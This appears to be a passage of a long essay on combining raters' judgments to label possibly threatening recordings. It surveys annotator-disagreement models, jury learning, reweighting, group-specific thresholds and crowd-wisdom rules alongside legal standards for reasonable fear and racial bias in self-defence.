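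Patel and colleagues give reasons to expect AI models to share mistakes. Many leading models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, and developers build and adjust them in similar ways. Patel and colleagues also cite research in which different models gave very similar answers to open-ended questions. If the errors of any two models correlate at 0.5, then by the formula for effective votes, a panel of fifteen is equivalent to 15/(1 + 14 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent models, and no panel, however large, could be equivalent to more than two.

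More disagreement among models doesn't necessarily make a panel more accurate. On the Ring videos, Claude and GPT-4 gave different kinds of answer about calling the police in 77% of cases, and Claude and Gemini did in 65%. Much of this variety came from Claude. In neighbourhoods without a white majority, it recommended calling the police for 45.4% of videos with a crime and 45.1% of those without. Its votes there barely distinguished the two, so adding them to a panel would increase disagreement without improving accuracy.

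A panel can do worse than its best member. Suppose one of fifteen models is right about 90% of recordings, and the other fourteen are right about 80% and all misjudge the same recordings. The majority is right about 80% of the time, and the best model's vote never changes the result. If the engineers weight each model by how often it agrees with the rest, the best model gets the lowest weight, just as Dee and Eli got the lowest weights.

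## Changing who judges and how their votes are combined

A majority vote discards Dee and Eli's answers about the phone, the wallet and the keys, and weighting raters by how often they agree with the rest gives those two even less influence. Researchers have tried to improve on this by keeping the dissenting answers, choosing who votes, counting the votes differently, or letting the voters talk to each other. Most of these methods can remove errors that differ between people, but they can remove a shared bias only if some of the raters lack it or if the developer adds an assumption from outside the votes.

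### Keeping every rater's answer

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a language model to predict each rater's answer separately. One shared part of the network processes the text, and a small output layer for each rater predicts that rater's answer. About three of 18 raters had judged each post from the social network Gab for hate speech, but the trained model predicts how all 18 would have judged it.

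A third of the raters who saw the post "Agreed. Traitors deserve to be shot. PERIOD." called it hate speech. A model trained on majority labels classified it as hateful, although most of those raters had not. The model with separate outputs predicted that 39% of raters would call it hate speech, which matches the real majority's verdict and also shows a moderator that people would disagree.

On the Gab posts, the separate outputs scored 59.5 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, compared with 57.3 for training on majority labels. On Reddit comments, they did better for only two of the six emotions. When the researchers dropped raters who had labelled few comments, the separate outputs did better for four, mostly by less than the variation between training runs.

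But F1 here measures agreement with the majority vote, so a higher score can't show that the model is less biased than the majority. The improvement probably comes from reducing idiosyncratic error, which depends on which three raters happened to see a post. On the jacket recordings, Ana, Ben and Cal's outputs would still outnumber Dee and Eli's about the phone, but the engineer would at least see the three-to-two split and could ask someone to check.

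Giving each rater a separate output becomes hard to scale when there are thousands of raters. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) instead group raters who tend to give the same answers and model each group. They report that this works better than modeling majority labels or individual raters across 40 datasets in 18 languages. They too score the models against majority labels.

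Predicting individuals' judgments remains hard. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted how particular raters would answer. On a dataset about irony, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. The winning team found that a rater's past answers helped a great deal, while demographic information hardly helped. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results are little evidence of how well a system could predict the fears of someone new.

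### Choosing a jury

Even when raters' answers are kept separate, someone has to decide which ones to act on. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the developer does this by specifying the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men of various races. The program draws raters who fit that description, predicts how each would rate a comment, and averages the twelve predictions. It does this for 100 such juries and reports the median of their averages.

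The predictions were fairly good. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, a standard model missed individual raters' answers by 0.90 on average. Adding information about the groups a rater belonged to reduced this error to 0.81, and adding the rater's identity as well reduced it to 0.61. The standard model was much worse at predicting black raters' answers than white raters' (1.12 against 0.87), and the new model nearly eliminated that difference (0.65 against 0.60).

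Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to compose juries. In the 16 juries they analysed, the share of seats held by non-white raters was 2.9 times their share in the original data. Using these juries changed an average of 13.6% of the decisions, mostly on comments that raters already disagreed about. The choice of jurors therefore matters, but the study doesn't establish that the new labels are more accurate, because nobody had an independent standard of toxicity to compare them with.

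Replacing one juror can change the label. Suppose 60% of raters from community X see an attack in a jacket recording, and 35% of raters from community Y do. With eight jurors from X and four from Y, the average is 51.7% and the label is "attack". With seven from X and five from Y, it is 49.6% and the label is "no attack". Gordon and colleagues built a tool that searches for the smallest change in the jury that flips the label, so a developer can see how much the label depends on her choice of jury. She still has to decide which jury to use, and they acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors, even by accident, will get a racist model.

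Their best argument is that the people who label an ordinary dataset are a jury too. In their dataset, that jury was 74% white, and nobody had deliberately chosen that makeup.

Later researchers disagree about how well demographic descriptions identify different points of view. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that Gordon and colleagues never tested whether demographics improve predictions when the model already identifies each rater individually. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on five datasets. Jury Learning often came second, but did much worse on toxicity, the task its inventors had used to demonstrate it. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) finds that combinations of traits help predict raters' answers, although an earlier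 study of single traits had found no benefit.

*Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports that adding race and gender to data on real jurors' attitudes did not improve predictions of their leanings. The most useful attitudes concerned workplace fairness and discrimination, so the result may not carry over to self-defence. If it does, a developer could choose a racially diverse panel whose members still all find the same person threatening.

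### Giving some raters more weight

A developer who can't recruit more raters from community Y can give extra weight to those she has. Survey researchers routinely calculate such weights by dividing each group's share of the population by its share of the sample. Suppose she has 80 raters from X and 20 from Y, but the town is half X and half Y. Each rater from X gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each from Y gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The share of votes for "attack" falls from 55% to 47.5%, which changes the label.

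Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, do much the same by copying the labels of under-represented raters, so that any training program can use the result. They tested this with 3,000 tweets and two invented types of rater. One type was 5 to 30 percentage points more likely than the real raters to call a tweet offensive, and the other was less likely by the same amount. When the first type was under-represented, the trained model's probabilities differed from the real vote shares. Copying that type's labels corrected nearly all of the difference but had little effect on yes-or-no accuracy.

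For hate speech, which was rarer, copying didn't help overall, though it looked more useful on tweets that divided the raters. Threats are usually rare too, so a developer may not get the better result. The simulation also gave the two types of rater opposite biases. These largely cancel in a balanced pool, except on tweets where the real vote share was close to 0% or 100%. If real raters from both communities overestimate danger, a balanced pool will still overestimate it.

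Reweighting also makes the average less precise, because the average then depends heavily on a few people. With 80 raters from X and 20 from Y, the 100 weighted ratings are about as informative as 64 equally weighted ones, and with 95 and 5, about as informative as 19. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) discusses this loss of precision in surveys and notes that no weight can represent a group with nobody in the sample. *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) found that simple weighted voting worked well when votes were sparse, while more elaborate models needed more votes.

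The same three researchers also tried giving less weight to very active raters, such as the Place Pulse volunteer who made 7,168 comparisons. In the simulations in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023), this improved the labels when the busiest raters were the least accurate and made them worse otherwise. On one real dataset with two labels per item, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.9%. But a developer can't tell whether her busiest raters are less accurate than the others without true answers to check them against.

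### A different threshold for each group

FairCrowd, an algorithm by Singer and colleagues, changes how many votes it takes to label someone a threat, without altering the votes themselves. The threshold depends on the group of the person being judged, regardless of who the raters are.

The algorithm starts from an estimated probability that the right label is "threat", which can simply be the share of votes. Normally the label is "threat" if this exceeds one half. The developer chooses the largest group gap she will accept, and FairCrowd finds the adjustment, *β*, that meets this limit at the smallest expected cost in accuracy. If group B is labelled a threat more often than group A, the thresholds become:

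- for group B, 1/2 + *β*/(2 × B's share of the items);
- for group A, 1/2 − *β*/(2 × A's share of the items).

If the groups are the same size, both thresholds move by *β*. If a fifth of the recordings show people from group B, B's threshold moves four times as far as A's.

With five raters there are only six possible vote shares, so many recordings can fall exactly on a threshold. FairCrowd may then label some of them "threat" at random to get the gap right, so two men from the same group with the same votes can receive different labels.

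To see when the adjustment is justified, suppose the company has 1,000 recordings of each group, and the raters vote like this:

| Recordings in each group | Votes for "attack", group A | Votes for "attack", group B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | 85% |
| 300 | 40% | 55% |
| 500 | 10% | 25% |

A majority vote labels 200 people in group A and 500 in group B as attackers, a gap of 30 points. If the developer allows no gap, FairCrowd lowers A's threshold to 45%, raises B's to 55%, and counts ties in group B as "no attack". It then labels 200 people in each group as attackers.

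Suppose first that only the 200 men in the top row of each group had weapons. Then the raters added 15 points to their suspicion of everyone in group B, and the majority wrongly accused 300 people. FairCrowd classifies every recording correctly. It removes a bias that all the raters shared, which no reweighting of their votes could have done.

Now suppose that the 300 men from group B in the middle row also had weapons, perhaps because the cameras covering group B were in more dangerous places. Then the majority is right about everyone, but FairCrowd misses 300 of the 500 real attackers in group B.

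Because the votes are the same in both cases, FairCrowd must treat them the same way. It works in the first case, where the true rate of attacks is 20% in both groups, and fails in the second, where the rates are 20% and 50%. The correction comes from the developer's assumption that the rates are equal, not from the raters' votes. Even when that assumption is true, the algorithm can produce equal rates and still pick out the wrong people.

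A developer might still want to label equal shares of each group as threats when the true rates differ. If each label sends a police officer to someone's door, she may think it unfair for one group to receive more visits, even if equalizing them means missing some attacks. That is a moral argument, and she would have to defend it to the people hurt in those attacks.

Singer and colleagues tried FairCrowd on Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants. They report that a majority vote kept about the same F1 score no matter how small a gap between groups they allowed. But the county's arrest records show a 12-point difference between black and white defendants, and Singer and colleagues tested limits as low as one point. Whether so low a limit corrects the raters or overrides a real difference depends on how far one trusts those records.

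### More than one consensus

Cultural consensus theory assumes that raters who disagree may belong to communities with different beliefs. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, compare the method to grading a test without an answer key, by working out the key and the test-takers' grades at the same time. The version they build on can have several keys, one for each community. Raters answer from their own community's key, with larger errors when they know the culture less well or the question is harder. The model also accounts for rating habits, such as using only the top of the scale.

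This kind of model suits questions where a community's understanding partly determines the answer, such as whether "I know where you live" is a threat in a particular group of friends. On the six recordings, it could assign Ana, Ben and Cal one answer key and Dee and Eli another. But as with other methods that cluster raters, we couldn't use it to determine which key was right.

The model also cannot detect a bias that a whole community shares. Suppose everyone in a community rates danger one point too high. The model fits the ratings equally well whether it treats the extra point as each rater's personal habit or as part of the community's answer key. Gürkan and Suchow extend the theory with neural networks so it can estimate a community's answer to a new question. They report that the extended model predicts consensus better for topics including risk and first impressions, but it still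 doesn't test whether the consensus is correct.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A minority sometimes knows something the majority doesn't, and often realizes that most people don't know it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this to find the better answer. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of what share of people will give each answer. Their rule chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted.

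For example, in the recording where a phone rings faintly just before the man's hand moves, twenty raters hear the ring and answer "no attack", while the other eighty answer "attack". The eighty think the case is obvious and predict that 95% of raters will say "attack". The twenty realise that most people will miss the ring, and predict 85%.

| | Raters | Predicted share for "attack" |
|---|---|---|
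| Answer "attack" | 80 | 95% |
| Answer "no attack" | 20 | 85% |
| Average prediction | | 93% |
| Actual share | | 80% |

People expected 7% of raters to say "no attack", and 20% did. The rule therefore chooses "no attack", against a four-to-one majority.

The reasoning behind it is that people are unsure what really happened, so their predictions mix two possibilities. Suppose 20% of raters say "no attack" when the man is harmless and 2% say it when he is dangerous. A sensible prediction lies between these figures, so the actual share will be higher than predicted if he is harmless and lower if he is dangerous.

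Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on questions such as whether a city is a state capital and whether a skin lesion is malignant. The rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. These questions all have definite answers, and some respondents had relevant knowledge.

The rule fails when people predict one another badly. Suppose sixty of 100 raters say "attack" because of a stereotype, and predict that 70% will agree. The other forty watch the man's hand, think anyone can see he is harmless, and predict that only 30% will say "attack". The average prediction is 54%. The rule chooses the stereotyped answer because 60% say "attack", which is more than predicted.

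Choosing the surprisingly popular answer can also overturn a correct majority. If a man really pulls a knife, ninety of a hundred raters may say "attack" and predict that 98% will say so, while ten careless raters say "no attack" but predict that 90% will say "attack". The average prediction for "attack" is 97.2%, but only 90% choose it. "No attack" is therefore more popular than predicted, and the method selects it even though it is wrong.

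The rule might help correct a stereotype that some people reject but know to be common, because those people would expect others to see a threat. It can't correct a stereotype that everyone holds. If all hundred raters say "attack" and expect everyone else to say it too, no answer is more common than they expected.

### Letting the judges talk

All the methods above combine answers from people who never meet. Discussion can make people's answers better or worse, as Kerr and colleagues found when they compared the biases of groups and individuals.

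In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006), six-person mock juries watched the trial of a black man accused of sexual assault. Some juries were all white, and others had four white and two black members. The mixed juries talked for about 51 minutes on average, compared with 38 for the all-white ones. They also discussed more facts of the case and made fewer factual mistakes. White jurors themselves raised more facts and made fewer errors when they sat on mixed juries, so the black jurors' contributions explain only part of the difference.

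White jurors on mixed juries were also more lenient before anyone had discussed the case. About a third of them favoured conviction, compared with about half of those on all-white juries. Apparently, just knowing that they would discuss the case in a mixed group made a difference. The trial had no true outcome, so nobody can say whether the lenient jurors were right, but making fewer factual errors is an improvement whatever the verdict.

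This gain would be hard to reproduce by computer. Gordon and colleagues say their method leaves out deliberation. It predicts how each rater would answer alone, so a white rater's predicted vote stays the same whoever the other eleven jurors are.

Klein and Epley (2015), in *Group Discussion Improves Lie Detection*, studied judgments with known answers. In four experiments, individuals who watched speakers and judged whether they were lying did only slightly better than chance. Small groups that discussed each statement did better, mainly because they caught more lies. Combining the separate votes of people who hadn't talked gave no such advantage.

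Condorcet's arithmetic suggests why. People tend to believe what they hear, so a typical listener might recognise 65% of truths but only 45% of lies. A majority vote of three such listeners, judging independently, would recognise 72% of truths and 43% of lies. Overall accuracy would rise only from 55% to about 57%, and the group would catch fewer lies than one person. To do better on lies, somebody has to notice a clue and tell the others, as Dee could have done about the man's hand.

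Detecting a lie differs from detecting an attack, and an onlooker on a dim street has no time to confer. A labelling project does, so it could let raters discuss the recordings they disagreed on, and use recordings with known outcomes to test whether discussion helped. Without that test, the project couldn't tell whether the raters had become more accurate or had only come to agree.

### When every group leans the same way

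Suppose a company consults three groups, and they overestimate the share of attackers by 10, 15 and 25 percentage points. Any weighted average of their estimates will be between 10 and 25 points too high. Even using only the first group's estimate leaves an error of 10 points, and the company would need to know who actually attacked to identify that group as the most accurate. Similarly, if more than half of every available group misjudges a recording, a large jury will probably misjudge it too, whatever mix of groups it contains.

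Real groups can lean in the same direction in this way, as Chicago residents of every race did when they judged disorder. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, used ten public datasets of judgments and found a similar pattern for faces. People differed in how much weight they gave each facial feature, but rarely in whether it raised or lowered their rating. In one dataset of 2,501 people rating attractiveness, only 1.6% went against the general pattern. But for artworks, 28% of raters went against the general preference on the main scale, which ran from abstract to figurative.

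Attractiveness is different from threat, and a shared taste in faces isn't an error. But if threat judgments have the same structure as attractiveness judgments, a developer looking for raters who don't find a certain kind of face alarming may find only raters who are less alarmed by it. Including more of these raters on the panel would reduce the bias but not remove it.

When groups differ, someone has to decide whose votes count. A town that wants to label its street recordings could ask the residents of those streets, the young men whom the cameras mostly film, or the police officers who would respond. Missed attacks harm the residents and false alarms harm the young men, so both groups have a claim to be heard. If the town put the choice of raters to a vote, it would first have to decide who could vote.

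## Judging fear by a norm instead of by what is typical

A town that can't agree on whose votes to count could adopt a rule instead. It could, for example, tell raters and jurors to disregard the group a man seems to belong to when they decide whether his movements were threatening. A fear that depended on a stereotype would then be unreasonable however many people shared it. But if men from one group do attack strangers more often, people following the rule would have to ignore something true about the danger they face.

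### When the stereotype has some truth

Armour gives this objection to a character he calls the "intelligent Bayesian", a name he takes from the economist Walter Williams. The reasonable racist relies on how many people share his fear, while the Bayesian relies on crime figures and says he is only following Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. When Armour wrote in 1997, black people made up 12% of the American population and 62% of those arrested for armed robbery. Their arrest rate for that crime was about twelve times that of everyone else.

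Armour answers that twelve times a very small risk can still be a very small risk. He imagines two drawers of a thousand marbles, one with a single red marble and the other with twelve. Someone who reaches into either drawer is very unlikely to pull out a red one. In 1994, police arrested fewer than 2% of black men for violent crimes, including bar fights and domestic violence as well as attacks on strangers. If that were the chance that the man in the bank lobby was about to attack, and fifty women each shot one such man, forty-nine of the dead would be innocent.

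This is a good answer to someone who is afraid of a man merely for walking in. It is weaker once he has done something alarming, because the theorem multiplies the odds of an attack by the strength of the new evidence. Suppose that one man in a thousand from group A is an attacker and twelve in a thousand from group B are, as in Armour's drawers. The chance of an attack then depends on how much more often attackers make a certain gesture than harmless men do:

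| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any gesture | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| After a gesture 20 times as common among attackers | 2% | 20% |
| After a gesture 100 times as common among attackers | 9% | 55% |

After the strongest gesture, the man from group B is more likely than not to be attacking, and the man from group A probably isn't. So group membership is still relevant despite the low base rate.

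However, the Bayesian needs the ratio of twelve to be right for the man in front of him, and Armour gives several reasons to doubt it. Arrest figures partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest. Much of the difference in crime rates also comes from poverty, so someone who has already allowed for a poor neighbourhood counts poverty twice if he then allows for race. If the remaining ratio is two instead of twelve, the chances after the strongest gesture are 9% and 17%.

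A stereotype can also enter the calculation a second time by changing how the gesture looks. Armour points out that people don't store stereotypes the way they store batting averages, and that a stereotype of violence makes them see violence in ambiguous behaviour. Suppose the gesture is 20 times as common among attackers, but when a man from group B makes it, the onlooker sees it as five times stronger evidence of an attack than it is. She will think the chance of an attack is 55% when it is 20%, and she may sincerely believe she is only following the statistics.

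Even at the correct figure of 20%, four out of five men from group B who make the gesture are harmless, and none of them can lower his risk of being hit by changing groups. Armour therefore separates whether a belief is accurate from whether it is reasonable to act on it. He describes a pregnant black woman who was waiting outside a Times Square cinema at eleven at night while her husband fetched the car. A police officer arrested her for loitering for prostitution, and she was strip-searched in jail. Armour is willing to suppose that statistics supported the officer's suspicion. The arrest was still outrageous, because the officer did so little to check before doing something so harmful.

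Armour wants the defender to weigh the added risk to herself of waiting for a clearer sign against the harm to others if she doesn't wait. Not waiting injures innocent people and keeps many others away from cash machines, shops and streets where they might frighten someone. He notes that we already accept extra danger for much smaller benefits, for instance when we raise speed limits. He concludes that she must wait as long before using force against a black man as she would against a white man.

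The comparison with speed limits is imperfect, since most people who face the danger of fast roads also get the convenience. If the base rates really differ, waiting equally long exposes the onlooker, or the passer-by she wants to protect, to more danger from one group than from the other. Armour thinks equal treatment justifies this extra danger. He may be right, but his argument is moral, and better crime statistics could change the estimate of the danger without settling whether it is justified.

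### Imagining the races switched

Jurors who accept that race shouldn't affect their judgment still have to notice when it does. Lee (1996), in *Race and Self-Defense*, proposes that judges give a "race-switching" instruction, which asks jurors to imagine the same events with the races of the defendant and the victim exchanged. If they reach a different conclusion about whether the defendant acted reasonably, that suggests racial bias. The wording she now recommends then tells them to evaluate the case again from a neutral perspective.

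The two jacket recordings come close to doing this for the jurors. A juror who sees an attack in the first and not in the second can attribute the difference only to the man's group. But the recordings change only the stranger's group, whereas Lee's instruction switches the races of both the defendant and the victim. If a juror's verdict changes after both switches, he may have been too afraid of the stranger or too sympathetic to the onlooker, and he can't tell which. If the defendant and victim are the same race, exchanging their races changes nothing.

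The instruction also gives a juror no way to choose between his two verdicts. He could become consistent by condemning the onlooker in both versions or by acquitting her in both. The intelligent Bayesian wouldn't be troubled by the exercise, because he expects his answers to differ and thinks they should. Race-switching detects departures from a norm of equal treatment, so it can correct a juror only if he already accepts that norm.

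Some standard instructions require only that the defendant's beliefs be honest and reasonable. Besides race-switching, Lee would tell jurors that the defendant's actions must be reasonable too. A juror could then find that the onlooker's fear was understandable but that she should have shouted or pulled the passer-by back instead of breaking the stranger's wrist. This makes the typical person's fear less decisive, because even a fear everyone shares doesn't settle what a person may do about it.

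Thirty years later, Lee (2026), in *Combating the Colorblind Courtroom*, argues that other proposed instructions warn jurors about implicit bias without giving them any tool for reducing it. She thinks most judges consider it inappropriate to draw attention to race at all, and there is some reason for their caution. *Can Explicit Instructions Reduce Expressions of Implicit Bias* describes an experiment in which mock jurors who heard a special instruction about implicit bias judged the strength of the defence's case in subtly different ways from those who heard an ordinary one. The researchers warn that a badly written instruction could increase bias in some jurors, or make jurors more confident without making them less biased. Their instruction did not use race-switching, but the same risks apply to it. A juror who imagines the switch and feels no difference may conclude that he is unbiased,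 although his only evidence is his own imagination.

### An observer who knows about bias

Judges can also change the imaginary person in a legal test. The Washington Supreme Court did this in 2022, though in a case about police seizure, not self-defence.

In April 2019 a sheriff's deputy found Palla Sum asleep in a parked car. He asked Sum for identification and implied that he was investigating a car theft. Sum gave a false name, and later drove off and crashed. The car was his own. The deputy had no lawful ground for detaining Sum when he asked for identification, so the false name was admissible as evidence only if Sum was still free to leave at that point.

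In *State of Washington v. Palla Sum*, Yu (2022) wrote for the court that judges deciding whether police have seized someone must ask whether an objective observer could conclude that the person was not free to leave or to refuse a request. This observer knows that implicit, institutional and unconscious biases, as well as deliberate discrimination, have led police in Washington to stop and use force against people of colour disproportionately. The court held that the deputy had seized Sum, and it excluded from evidence the false name Sum had given.

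The court took the observer from a Washington rule on jury selection, under which a judge must refuse a lawyer's objection to a potential juror if an objective observer "could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in the objection. In both settings the court defined the observer by what he knows, not by how many Washington residents know the same things or how most of them would have felt in Sum's car. Prosecutors argued that Sum's race was irrelevant without statistics on how the local police treated people like him. Yu replied that such statistics can give a person's race more weight, but that their absence doesn't make race irrelevant.

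If a court used this observer in the jacket case, he would know that people tend to read danger into the movements of men from the stranger's group. He would therefore distrust his own alarm, even though eighty raters shared it. The same knowledge would make some other fears more reasonable. A black driver may fear that an officer will shoot him if he reaches for his licence, and a juror who has never had that fear may underestimate the grounds for it.

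But the low threshold set by "could", which protected an individual from the state in Sum's case, would help the state in a self-defence trial. A prosecutor could defeat the defence by showing that race *could* have influenced the onlooker's fear, which is nearly always true. Prosecutors in New York must disprove self-defence beyond a reasonable doubt, and a court could not keep that burden while accepting a possibility of bias as enough. The court would have to ask whether the observer, knowing what he knows, would be sure that the remaining evidence did not justify the onlooker's fear.

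### Signals that people can avoid giving

Washington's observer knows that people misjudge danger, but he has no list of what they may treat as dangerous. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen, who published as Bolinger, tries to say what that list should include. She starts by considering two mistakes.

*The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* (Bolinger, 2020) compares two cases. In the first, Alex follows Dahlia down a dark alley and rushes at her, only to scare her, and she stops him with a taser. In the second, an extremely reliable source wrongly tells a dignitary that a man called Alishan is an assassin, and she uses a taser on him when he comes to shake her hand. Bolinger thinks most people will agree that the dignitary wrongs Alishan, even though she isn't to blame, and that Dahlia does not wrong Alex. The dignitary's evidence may be just as strong as Dahlia's, so the strength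 of the evidence can't be what makes a mistake reasonable. This counts against the intelligent Bayesian, who relies on the strength of the evidence.

On Bolinger's account, if everyone relies on their own judgment, people who strike quickly are safer from attack than people who take care not to hurt the innocent, which rewards carelessness. The people who strike quickly are also more suspicious of some groups, so mistaken violence falls mostly on those groups. Bolinger argues that community members owe it to the people who bear this unfair share of the risk to cooperate in a norm that spreads it more fairly.

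Such a norm must be one that a frightened person can apply, so it can't require perfect reasoning about all the evidence. It also can't simply accept whatever evidence the person happens to have, since she may have noticed only what fitted her suspicions. Bolinger's solution is to let people rely on a limited set of signals of aggression. On her account, a defender's mistake is reasonable when all of these conditions hold:

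- She responds to something the other person did that counts as a signal of aggression.
- She has made a reasonable effort to get better evidence, and has no evidence that undermines the signal.
- **Publicity:** it is public knowledge in the community that giving this signal exposes a person to defensive force.
- **Burdens:** every member of the community can typically avoid giving it without undue cost.
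- Her force would have been permissible if the threat had been real, which means that it was necessary and proportionate.

Pointing a gun at someone meets the conditions on signals, but wearing a hoodie does not, even if many people find it threatening, because nobody should have to give up a harmless part of their culture to avoid being attacked. Being black in a mostly white neighbourhood doesn't meet the conditions either. Bolinger adds that groups with a history of unjust treatment owe less effort to avoid alarming others.

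She tests the account on a version of Armour's bank lobby in which the woman uses a taser and a black man really is statistically more likely to be a robber. Reaching into a pocket can't be the signal, because people have to do it to use a cash machine, and avoiding cash machines would be too great a burden. So the woman has no signal from the man that she may rely on, and she wrongs him, however rational her fear was. By contrast, a man who follows a lone woman through a car park and speeds up towards her could easily have taken another route or waited. If she mistakes him for an attacker, her mistake is reasonable even though he was only walking to his car.

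The jacket case lies between these two. People constantly reach into their jackets for phones, so that movement alone fails the burdens condition. A court might consider the whole sequence of stopping two steps from a stranger on a dim street and reaching in fast. People could avoid that sequence easily enough, but it isn't public knowledge that it exposes anyone to force. On balance, the onlooker's mistake probably isn't reasonable. If she heard the phone ring, she also had evidence that undermined the signal. Either way, the answer is the same for both recordings because the two men made the same movements.

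Agreement among people is useful here in a way that it isn't under the typical-person standard. Widespread agreement that a gesture is threatening helps make it a public signal, because people then know to avoid it, though no number of votes can turn a phone into a weapon. The eighty votes are therefore relevant to whether the gesture is a public signal, but not to whether avoiding it is too great a burden.

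A critic can object that stereotypes affect how people see the signals. Observers in Duncan's experiment took the same shove for violence or for play depending on who did it, and a report that someone "reached fast" may be biased in the same way. A wallet may look more like a gun in a black man's hand. Bolinger requires signals to consist of observable features, which helps more when a camera can measure the feature, such as a distance, than when a witness has to say what he saw in half a second. Even if people follow her account and don't openly use race as a reason, it can still affect what they see.

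Jurors would also have to decide what burden is undue and how much effort to get better evidence is reasonable. Bolinger admits this, but thinks these questions are easier than asking directly whether a mistake was reasonable, because jurors can answer them with general principles instead of choosing between two particular people. That seems right about burdens, since a juror can ask whether anyone should have to avoid reaching into a pocket before he knows who reached. It is harder to judge how much effort was reasonable apart from the case, since the onlooker had only a second.

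In *Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms*, Bolinger (2017) argues that a norm based simply on the evidence is unjust in a country with as much racial bias as the United States. If reformers can't modify it well enough, she thinks the only just alternative is to permit no mistaken use of force. The onlooker would then be responsible for the broken wrist even if the stranger had pointed a toy gun.

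The conditions are stricter for the police in some ways. W80 shot Jermaine Baker after briefings that the men in the car had guns. Under Bolinger's account, those briefings resemble the dignitary's reliable source, which alone did not make her mistake reasonable. W80 also relied on a movement of Baker's hands, but some officers had just told Baker to put his hands up. A person can't be expected to avoid a movement the police have ordered. Baker's companions could have avoided carrying an imitation gun, but W80 did not say he fired because of it. Police officers also often choose when an encounter begins, so they have more chance than an onlooker to get better evidence before they need it.

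### Blame and the biased defendant

Deciding that the onlooker wronged the stranger doesn't settle whether a court should punish her. Holroyd and Picinali argue that no reading of the reasonable person standard gives a satisfactory answer when the defendant's bias is implicit. They imagine a passenger on public transport who rejects racism but whose implicit bias makes two young black men look hostile and an object in one man's hand look like a weapon. The passenger sincerely believes they may kill him and uses potentially lethal force.

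If the reasonable person has no such bias, the passenger's belief is unreasonable and he loses the defence. Holroyd and Picinali think this is unfair to him because he may not have known about his bias, and no method reliably removes it. The bias also came from stereotypes and inequalities that society as a whole created, so the court would be punishing one person for a collective failure.

If the law calls a person reasonable as long as he isn't to blame for his mistaken belief, the passenger keeps the defence, but the law also signals to the public that people may use force because of a racist stereotype. Such a law treats the lives of black citizens as less worth protecting and helps the stereotype persist. Holroyd and Picinali use a distinction from the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen to explain why a court can't easily avoid this. Officials use a rule about self-defence to decide whom to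 punish, but the public also learns from it how they may behave, so a judge who means only to be merciful to one defendant also tells other people that they may act as he did.

English law has the same problem. Jurors may accept an unreasonable belief if it was honest, so a biased belief can support the defence. But when they use reasonableness as evidence of honesty, they must also decide whether a reasonable person would have the bias. If he wouldn't, reasonableness is a poor test of honesty, because many people honestly hold biased beliefs.

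Holroyd and Picinali suggest two ways of softening the dilemma. A partial defence could reduce murder to manslaughter, as some American states already allow for an honest but unreasonable belief. Or the law could treat the passenger's act as wrong but excused, so that the public wouldn't take his acquittal to mean that such acts are permitted. A court could also combine the two in a partial excuse. They call these measures palliative, since a partial defence still punishes someone who may not be to blame, and an excuse still treats killing because of a stereotype as forgivable. They think the dilemma would disappear in a society where people could fairly be expected to avoid the bias.

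An excuse would help the onlooker more than a rule that reduces murder to manslaughter, which doesn't apply to someone who broke a wrist. The excuse would let a court acquit her while recognising that the stranger had a right not to be hit. He might then have a claim to compensation, which Bolinger thinks a blameless defender can owe.

The court would still need to find out whether bias had affected her. Holroyd and Picinali suggest that an Implicit Association Test could provide evidence. This is the least convincing part of their proposal, because one person's scores vary too much from week to week to show what a defendant saw on one night.

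### Turning norms into labelling rules

Much of the dilemma disappears when the decision is about a label. An engineer who overrules eighty raters doesn't punish any of them, so she has no reason to excuse their bias by keeping it in the data. She can use the strict half of each legal proposal and judge it only by whether it produces better labels.

To apply Lee's instruction as a rule, the engineer makes a second version of each recording in which the man appears to belong to the other group, shows it to different raters, and averages the two results. This gives the right label for all six recordings from earlier. When the men with the phone, the wallet and the keys seem to belong to the other group, Ana, Ben and Cal no longer see an attack. Averaging lowers the attack vote from 60% to 30%, and the label becomes "no attack". The man with the knife keeps all his votes, because his gesture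 alarmed everyone whatever his group. For the tissue, the switched version raises the vote from 20% to 60%, but the average is only 40%, so the label stays "no attack".

The same rule fails on the jacket recording. The votes were 80% and 40%, so the average is 60%, and both men now count as attackers. This treats them equally, but only by applying the raters' mistake to the second man as well. Storing the lower figure would clear both men but would also miss more real attackers. Switching removes the effect of the group but leaves every other shared error in place.

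FairCrowd forces the two groups' totals closer together. Switching requires equal labels only for equal behaviour, so if more men from one group visibly attacked people, the labels would still reflect that. Switching discards any difference that only group membership could predict, which is the information the intelligent Bayesian wants to use.

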